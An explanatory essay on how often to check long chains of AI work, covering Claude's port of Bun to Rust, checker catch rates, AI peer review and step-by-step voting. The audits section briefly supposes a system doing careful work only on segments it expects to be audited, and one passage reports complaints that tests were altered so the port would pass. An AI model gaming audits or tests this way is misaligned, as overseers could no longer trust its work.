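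AI workers can safely continue while they wait for a check only if they can undo what they do in the meantime. They can delete a draft, but they can't take back an email to a customer or reuse a tissue sample.

### A million lines of code in eleven days

Jarred Sumner used Claude to port Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had caused crashes in Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port, which is an unusually well-documented chain of AI work. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't an independent judge of the result.

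The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. The port took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. It added slightly over a million lines and cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

The work went through these stages:

1. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Claude also analysed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. AI reviewers examined both documents and Sumner read them.
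2. The agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. They worked through about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
4. They got the program to start, and then fixed its commands one by one.
5. They ran Bun's existing tests and fixed failures until every test passed on six platforms.

Throughout the work, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning. Sumner also read a lot of the code himself, though he couldn't have read all of it carefully in the time available.

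Some checks had to come late. The agents weren't allowed to run the compiler during translation because it was slow, and no test could run until the whole program compiled. By then the agents had written hundreds of thousands of lines, none of which worked yet, according to Sumner.

If the agents had needed to restart the whole port after any mistake, and each of the 1,448 files had a 1% chance of containing one, a flawless translation would have taken about two million attempts. But the compiler reported where each error occurred, so the agents could fix it and leave the rest alone.

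If each mistake costs f to find and repair, however late someone finds it, the cost per step is about g + v/k + pf. This keeps falling as k increases, so a single check at the end is cheapest. Earlier checks are worthwhile only when a late repair costs more than an early one. A mistake in the Bun translation guide could have spread to all 1,448 files, while one in a single file was mostly a local problem, so it made sense to review the guide and try it on three files first.

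The $165,000 covers writing, reviewing and repairing together, so it doesn't give a value of r. It also leaves out Sumner's time and the checks after the merge, including eleven rounds of AI security review and continuous testing with automatically generated inputs.

By July, users and developers had found 19 faults that the port had introduced, and the team has fixed them all. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an agent had put a necessary action inside a type of assertion that Rust removes from the released version of a program, so the feature worked during development but failed for users. In another, an agent had left a temporary value in place, which reduced the number of filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

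The test suite was a strong check, with about 60,000 tests and over a million comparisons on one platform alone. But in May, Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported complaints that the developers had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but that doesn't rule out changes to them. If the complaints are right, passing those tests is weaker evidence that the Rust version behaves like the old one.

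Sumner also reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the number of a then-unreleased Bun version in his own copy, which supports the claim that Claude Code ships with the new code. Wide use without obvious trouble is some evidence of quality, but it would not reveal rare faults quickly.

### Where software, proofs and experiments fall

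The next table applies the formula to some measured or estimated ratios for these kinds of work. It treats each ratio as the effort needed for one check of a whole segment, and gives the best interval between checks for two error rates.

| Check | r | Interval if p = 1% | Interval if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning Lean's kernel on the Navier–Stokes proof | 0.002 | 1 | 1 |
| Formalising that proof so that Lean can check it | 0.19 | 4 | 1 |
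| A person spending half an hour on an AI-written code change | 2.6 | 15 | 4 |
| Replicating an experiment with a larger sample | 5.3 | 20 | 5 |
| Carrying out a research idea that a model wrote in five minutes | 1,200 | 92 | 9 |

The code review figure is based on an assumed reviewer cost of $100 an hour and on the $19 of AI use per change at the company that doubled its output.

Once someone has written a test suite or a formal proof, rerunning the check takes so little computing that workers should do it after every step. Often they can keep working while it runs. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model learned to write programs with proofs that they meet their specifications. The checking programs had time limits of 30 and 90 seconds and ran while the model was generating other work, so they didn't slow training.

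AI reviewers can be expensive. Ro and colleagues found that a single AI check could multiply the cost of a step by up to 53, partly because some checking methods use a larger model or several rounds of debate. The agents being checked used a small model, so the ratio would be lower if they used a more expensive one.

Experimental findings are expensive to check and have a high error rate. If half the findings in a chain were wrong, which is about the share that failed to replicate in SCORE, checking every one would be cheapest however much each check cost. With r = 5.3, each confirmed finding would cost about 12.6 times as much as an unchecked one. Skipping the checks would be worse, because a chain of five findings would have only a 3% chance of being entirely right.

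The values of r in the table can also mislead when longer segments take more work to check. Suppose a step takes an hour, and each review takes half an hour to get to know the project plus six minutes for every step. The reviewer spends six minutes per step however often the reviews happen, so only the half hour is a reason to check less often. Adding the six minutes to each step's hour gives an effective r of 30/66, or 0.45, and a best interval of six or seven steps. Zhao and colleagues point out that if all the work of a check is proportional to the length of the segment, the best interval is a single step.

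### Steps that differ in cost and risk

Real projects have easy and hard steps, so evenly spaced checks can waste money. Suppose one step costs 1 and fails 20% of the time, the next costs 20 and fails 1% of the time, and a check costs 1. The average total cost is 23.7 with a check after each step, compared with 27.8 with only a final check. The totals are the same if the expensive step comes first, because the check between them prevents a failure in the cheap step from forcing workers to redo the expensive one. A check is therefore most useful between a risky step and an expensive one, in either order.

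*When Should Users Check?* (2025) finds the best places for checks by working backwards from the end of a task. For every possible starting point, it calculates which next checkpoint would minimise the user's total time, so the intervals between checks can be uneven. In the model, if something looks wrong, the user goes through the steps to find and correct the first mistake, and the agent redoes only the steps after it.

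Ro and colleagues deliberately introduced faults at different points in AI workflows. Faults in the last step did the most harm to the final result, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most harm, since a misreading of the instructions could affect everything that followed. Later steps often corrected faults in the middle. The formula assumes that every mistake ruins its segment, so it probably overestimates the need for checks in the middle of such workflows.

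The same work can be split into more or fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 maths problems, each needing the answer to the one before. When the model did a whole chain in one call, it got 65 of 70 final answers right. When it worked in separate steps and checked each one, it got all 70 right but read about two and a half times as much text.

### Mistakes that repeat

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a hard project may cause many mistakes in a row. Zhao and colleagues show that this needn't matter much if the chance of a mistake at each step stays within known limits, whatever happened before. If it stays between 0.5% and 2%, for example, completing 100 steps with r = 1 and a check every ten steps takes, on average, as much work as 116 to 135 steps.

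Mistakes that recur on every attempt are a more serious problem. If every worker misreads the same ambiguous instruction, redoing the segment will never fix the mistake, and the formula will greatly underestimate the cost. After two or three failures, it makes sense to try a different model, clarify the instruction or ask a person to investigate.

### Mistakes that show only later

Some intermediate results can't be checked when the worker finishes them. A flaw in a training dataset may become visible only after several workers have used the dataset to train and test models. A check right after the dataset was created would miss the flaw, and the workers would save the faulty version as if it were safe.

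In *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for long computations in which small numerical errors grow until a check can detect them. They call perfect detectors "more a perspective than an actual proposal". If every error becomes detectable within D steps, their simplest method is to save the work every D − 1 steps and keep the last two saves. A passed check confirms the older work but not the newest, so the newer save may already contain an error. If a later check fails, the computer has to go back to the older save.

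The method works only if there is a known limit on how long an error can stay hidden. In research there often isn't one, and some results can be judged only when the whole project is finished. The chain can then be checked only at its end, whatever interval the formula gives. With 100 steps, reducing the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% lowers the average number of complete runs needed from 2.7 to 1.1. Shortening the chain to ten steps, with the error rate still at 1%, also lowers it to 1.1.

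## What happens when the checks miss errors?

The formula for the best interval between checks assumed that checks catch every mistake, but real checks miss some, and later workers then build on those mistakes.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a segment is wrong with probability q, and the check has catch rate s and never rejects a right segment. An attempt can then end in three ways:

- The segment is right and passes, with probability 1 − q.
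- The segment is wrong and passes, with probability q(1 − s).
- The segment is wrong and fails, with probability qs, and the workers redo it.

The workers keep trying until a segment passes, so the share of accepted segments that are wrong is

q(1 − s) / (1 − qs).

Suppose a chain of 100 steps has a 1% error rate per step and is checked in ten segments of ten steps. Each segment has about a 9.6% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If the check catches 90% of wrong segments, about 1.05% of the accepted segments are wrong, and the chance that all ten are right is about 90% (0.9895¹⁰). If it catches half, about 5% of the accepted segments are wrong, and the chance that the whole chain is right falls to 60%. With no check, that chance is 37%.

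As a rule of thumb, a check that catches a fraction s of errors reduces an error rate of p to about p(1 − s). If a check catches 90% of errors, workers who err once in 100 steps become about as reliable as unchecked workers who err once in 1,000. A chain of 1,000 steps would still be free of errors only about 35% of the time.

Checking more often does little about missed errors. With a 90% catch rate, the 100-step chain is right 85% of the time if the only check comes at the end, 90% if there is a check every ten steps, and still only about 90% if there is one after every step. The interval mainly determines how much work gets redone. (This assumes that the catch rate is the same for long and short segments. A long segment is harder to read closely, but it may also contain several mistakes, any of which could give it away.)

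A weak check can also make a project look like less work than it is. If each check takes as much work as one step and there is a check every ten steps, the 100-step chain takes about 120 steps' worth of work with a 90% catch rate and 116 with a 50% catch rate, because workers redo less when the checks catch fewer errors. Dividing by the chance that the chain is right gives the work per correct chain, which is about 134 steps with the 90% rate and 193 with the 50% rate.

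With the same check, much more of the accepted work is wrong when the attempts are poor. If 90% of attempts at a hard segment are wrong, and the check catches 90% of those and accepts every correct attempt, 47% of the accepted segments are wrong. Each rejected attempt leads to another, which may also be wrong and pass the check.

### What false rejections add

Let f be the share of right segments that the check rejects. An attempt now passes with probability

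a = (1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − s),

so each accepted segment takes 1/a attempts on average, and the share of accepted segments that are wrong is q(1 − s)/a. In the ten-segment example with a 90% catch rate, a 20% false rejection rate raises the average number of attempts from 1.09 to 1.36 and the total cost from 120 to 150. The chance that the chain is right also falls slightly, from 90% to 88%, since the extra attempts include some wrong ones that pass.

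A faulty test can reject the same correct answer every time, but the calculation above treats false rejections as random, so that a correct answer will probably pass on the next try. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) corrected the defects it could confirm in a benchmark of research-level scientific programming, and the accuracy of twelve leading models on the benchmark's subproblems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. If the checkpoints in a chain use faulty tests, workers could redo correct code indefinitely, or eventually replace it with wrong code that passes.

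### How well language models check answers

Many intermediate results have no tests, and the cheapest available checker is another language model. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines how much such a checker helps. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of a model's answers after a checker has filtered them, minus their accuracy before. If three of a model's five answers are right, its accuracy is 60%. If the checker keeps three answers and two of them are right, the accuracy rises to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

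The gap measures a gain in accuracy, so it is a different quantity from r. A checker can have a large gap and still cost ten times as much as the generator. For a single question, the gap is positive whenever the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (s > f).

Song and colleagues found that very small models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. They also had Qwen-2 models of different sizes check each other's answers to school-level maths problems. With one method of checking, the largest model raised the smallest one's accuracy by about 25 points but its own by only 2.4, partly because a model that is usually right has little room to improve. When the smallest model checked the largest one's answers, accuracy fell by about 4 points.

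*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the catch rate directly. It tested 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks covering maths, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each model answered the questions and judged answers from all the models, without seeing the correct answers.

Errors by stronger models were harder to detect. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. To explain the difference, Zhou and colleagues looked at individual examples. Weak models' solutions often contained contradictions that the checker could notice. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

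Finished work can be less reliable with a better worker if the checker catches a smaller share of that worker's errors. Suppose one worker gets 10% of segments wrong and the checker catches 68% of those. About 3.4% of the accepted segments are then wrong. If a better worker gets only 5% wrong but the checker catches 17% of those, 4.2% of the accepted segments are wrong. The better worker still saves money because fewer segments need redoing. The 10% and 5% error rates are made up for illustration.

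Difficulty had more effect on false rejections. Checkers accepted most correct answers to easy problems but rejected more of them as the problems got harder. One likely reason is that a checker often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so it rejects a correct answer when its own is wrong.

A stronger checker usually helped, but only a little on the hardest problems. The models in these two studies are now old, and most of the problems had a short final answer, so we don't know whether today's leading models show the same pattern on long pieces of research. But in both studies, the catch rate depended on which worker was paired with which checker, so a rate measured on last year's workers may be too high for this year's.

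### Recognising facts

Language models are also often better at recognising a fact than at recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the original fact before they lost the ability to confirm it.

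The same gap appeared in a commercial model. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If half of a worker's figures were wrong and GPT-5.4 checked them at those rates, 13% of the accepted figures would be wrong. The share would probably be higher if a model checked its own work, because the experimenters supplied the wrong scores in this test, and a model that gives a wrong score may well accept that same score when checking it.

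When a fact changes, a model may still accept the old answer. After Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a new answer, the models gave the new one when asked but still confirmed the old one as well. Commercial models had a milder version of this problem with the weekly American song chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the stated position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. A checker like this could easily accept last quarter's revenue figure as this quarter's.

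Using a checker from a different company helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent. On share prices, the GPT and Gemini models were each more than 90% accurate, but they were wrong together more than twice as often as they would be by chance.

### Finding errors in scientific papers

A chain of AI researchers would hand over something more like a research paper than a maths answer. Several groups have measured how many errors AI systems find in papers, either by planting errors or by using papers with known ones.

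*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of papers with errors that their authors had acknowledged or that had led to a retraction. The best system in the original tests found 21.1% of the errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) later tested Google's tool on 29 errors in equations and proofs from that collection. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. The full tool, which divides a paper into parts and examines each one closely, found 89.7%.

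The jump from 21.1% overstates the progress, because Google used a subset of the errors and judged more leniently whether a system had found one. The comparison between one call and the full tool is fairer, but it is only 16 errors against 26, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Two studies from November 2026 tested AI peer reviewers by planting errors in papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers with 357 planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 systems on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors.

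| Papers | Best system | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | Skepthical, which combines several models with tools | 70.6% |
| Machine learning | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81.1% |
| Psychology | GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning | 71% |

These rates are more than twice the roughly 30% that individual human reviewers managed in the medical journals' experiments, though the papers and errors differed. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, so the best current systems may do better. Zubeldia and colleagues developed Skepthical themselves, and its lead over GPT-5.5 in astrophysics nearly disappeared when they gave GPT-5.5 shorter instructions.

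Catch rates varied widely by type of error. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors but only 47% of the misreported citations, and no other system found more than 27% of those. To check the citations, Skepthical had to fetch and read the cited papers. Claude Code could also have fetched them but never did. With the same model and tools, replacing a one-sentence request for a referee report with detailed instructions raised Claude Code's catch rate by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning.

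Missing information was especially hard to notice, because a checker given only the finished text has to know what ought to be there. Litvak created some of the errors by deleting text, including all seven that no system found. For example, Litvak removed from one paper the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

Pooling the results of all 11 systems in Litvak's test raised the number of errors found from 71 to 93 out of 100. If the systems had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100 between them. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors.

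### What a list of possible errors costs to read

None of these tests shows how often an AI reviewer would reject a sound paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it found. Some of the other comments may have been about real faults in the original papers, but somebody would have to read them all to find out.

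Zubeldia and colleagues examined false alarms by running the systems on the papers without planted errors. A panel of AI models, helped by some automatic calculations, judged only 2.8% of Skepthical's comments on the astrophysics papers clearly false. But Skepthical made 106 comments on 15 papers, about seven each. If one comment were enough to fail a checkpoint, hardly any paper would pass. A chain therefore needs a rule for which comments justify redoing the work, and that rule determines both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. Comments about mathematics need particular caution because, across the main commercial models, the panel judged 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

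More passes give people more reports to read, much as worthless submissions do in a bug bounty. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a model reports ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the one fatal error. After ten readings, a person must read about 100 reports, of which perhaps one matters.

### When right results become rare

As with the 4,000 attempted proofs, a check that works well while right results are common can fail once they are rare. *NOVA* analyses this contamination trap in a system that generates candidate results, checks them, keeps the ones that pass and learns from them. Let M be the share of candidates that are both right and new, and U the share that are wrong. The remaining candidates are right but already known. If the check accepts a share t of the right candidates and a share 1 − s of the wrong ones, then for every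 new right result it lets in about

(1 − s)U / (tM)

wrong ones.

Suppose a check accepts 90% of right candidates and 2% of wrong ones. Early on, 30% of candidates are right and new, and 60% are wrong. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 270 new right results and 12 wrong ones pass, so about 4% of the additions are wrong. Later, when most of the easy discoveries have been made, only 1% of candidates are right and new, and 90% are wrong. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 9 new right results and 18 wrong ones now pass. Two-thirds of the additions are wrong, even though the check still rejects 98% of wrong candidates.

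Keeping wrong results to 10% of those accepted in the later stage would require a false acceptance rate of about 0.11%, which means catching about 99.9% of wrong candidates. If new right results became another ten times rarer, the false acceptance rate would have to fall by another factor of ten. A higher rate would be tolerable only if the generator also produced fewer wrong candidates.

In this model, false rejections do less damage than false acceptances. They slow discovery, but a correct result that is rejected once can be produced again and pass, provided its chance of passing never falls below some minimum. A wrong result that is accepted stays in the collection. If the system then trains on what it has accepted, it may produce more results like the wrong one, and each of those could also pass.

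*NOVA* is a mathematical model that treats discoveries as separate items drawn at random. In real research, people sometimes notice a wrong result because it conflicts with later ones. But the basic arithmetic needs few assumptions and applies to any search in which most candidates are wrong.

### A cheap check often and a costly one occasionally

One remedy is to use two checks. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and the only perfect check takes as much work as 100 steps. If that check is used alone, it is best to run it every 50 steps, and the total work averages the equivalent of 496 steps.

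If an AI review after every step takes a tenth as much work as the step and catches 80% of mistakes, the error rate among accepted steps falls to about 0.2%. It is then best to run the perfect check only once, at the end, where the chain passes 82% of the time. The average total is 258 steps' worth of work, about half the previous total, and the final result is just as reliable. Even a review that caught only half the mistakes would lower the total to about 350.

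The saving is so large because the low-effort review prevents most of the failures that the more laborious check would otherwise find. A few false rejections matter little at this level, since redoing one step takes little work. If the review also rejected 10% of correct steps, the total would rise only from 258 to about 279.

The second check has to find errors that the first one misses, and a high price doesn't guarantee that. In Litvak's test, the commercial service Refine.ink cost about $50 a paper and found 57 errors, while GPT-5.5 cost $0.30 and found 71. But Refine.ink found more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did, so it may be worth paying for as a second check, even though it is a poor choice as the only one.

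Two AI reviews that make similar mistakes can't replace a final check of a different kind, such as rerunning an experiment. If no such check exists, the errors that both reviews miss will stay in the result.

### Random audits

When a thorough check takes too much work to apply to everything, auditors can apply it to a random sample of accepted work. This removes few errors directly, because auditors who examine a tenth of the accepted segments find at most a tenth of the mistakes that got through. In the ten-segment example with a 90% catch rate, the chance that the chain is right would rise only from 90% to 91%.

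Audits are more useful for measuring how good the routine check is. Suppose 8.6% of attempts fail the routine check, and thorough audits show that another 1% of attempts were wrong but passed. If all the rejections were justified, the routine check caught 8.6/9.6, or about 90%, of the wrong attempts. Also auditing some of the rejected attempts would show whether the rejections were justified.

As with comprehension audits, common failures are much quicker to detect than rare ones. If two-thirds of the accepted results are wrong, as in the later stage of the discovery example, five random audits have a 1 in 243 chance of finding no errors. But it takes about 300 audits with no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted segments are wrong. A short chain has far fewer segments than that, so this assurance is practical only for an organisation that runs many similar chains.

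Another way to estimate the catch rate is to plant known errors, which is faster than waiting for natural mistakes. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate near 90%, the estimate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points. But as Litvak points out, planted errors may differ from natural ones, and nobody knows how common each kind of natural error is.

The sample has to be unpredictable, because a system that could predict which segments would be audited could do careful work on those alone. For the same reason, the producer of a matrix product mustn't know in advance the coin tosses used to check it.

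### Voting at every step

Some tasks need no separate checker, because several workers can do the same step and compare answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

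They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, which made roughly one mistake per thousand moves. At that rate, a run without any checking would contain about a thousand mistakes. For each move, they did the following:

1. They gave the model the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the discs.
2. The model returned the next move and the resulting position.
3. They discarded any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, since such answers were more often wrong.
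4. They repeated this until one answer had three more votes than any other, and passed that answer to the next step.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

To see why a lead of three is enough, suppose that each vote is wrong with probability p and that all the wrong votes agree, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

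1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

which is close to pᵏ when p is small. With one mistake in a thousand votes, a lead of two would give about one wrong move in a million, so the full run would probably contain a mistake. A lead of three reduces this to one in a billion. The average number of votes per step is about k/(1 − 2p), or just over three here. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making the task a thousand times longer would add about one vote to it.

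The next table compares voting with the other methods on a chain of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, with effort measured in steps. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that no check rejects correct work.

| Method | Average cost | Chance that the whole chain is right |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 | 37% |
| Check after every step that costs 0.1 and catches 80% | 111 | 82% |
| Check every ten steps that costs 1 and catches 90% | 120 | 90% |
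| Voting with a lead of two | 204 | 99% |
| Check after every step that costs 0.1 and catches 80%, then a perfect check at the end that costs 100 | 258 | 100% |
| Voting with a lead of three | 306 | 99.99% |

Voting at least doubles the work, which is a drawback when each step already takes a lot of work. But the chance of an error falls quickly with each extra vote. An ordinary check would have to catch about 99% of errors to match voting that requires a lead of two votes.

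That advantage depends on mistakes being scattered. An average error rate of 1% could mean that the model always gets one step in a hundred wrong in the same way, which voting can't fix. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead. Meyerson and colleagues found more repeated mistakes than chance would produce, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced the repetition.

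### Why voting needs one definite answer

In the Hanoi run, two votes counted as the same only if they matched exactly. That works because the given strategy allows exactly one right next move from each position. But two good proofs of the same theorem, or two good designs for an experiment, will almost never match word for word, so no answer would build up a lead even if every worker did the step well.

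A wrong answer can also win a vote when the votes for right answers are split. For example, if 75% of workers propose a sound experiment, divided equally among five designs, and the other 25% all propose the same flawed one, each sound design gets 15% of the votes and the flawed one will usually win.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge which answers mean the same thing, which would help when answers differ only in wording. But deciding whether two versions of a research plan are equivalent can be about as hard as judging whether either is right, and the model can also make mistakes.

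Letting the workers discuss their answers is a different method with different risks, because once one worker has persuaded the others, their votes are no longer independent. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of how separate checks combine to make a network reliable, and treats the million-step run as a related case. It excludes debate between models because a debater can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

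The Hanoi task was also unusually easy to divide because the prompt included a known strategy for solving it, and the model only had to apply that strategy a million times. Voting can work the same way in a chain of research for steps such as extracting a number from a table or applying a stated rule to a record. Choosing which experiment to run next still requires a check that can identify a good answer nobody else has given.
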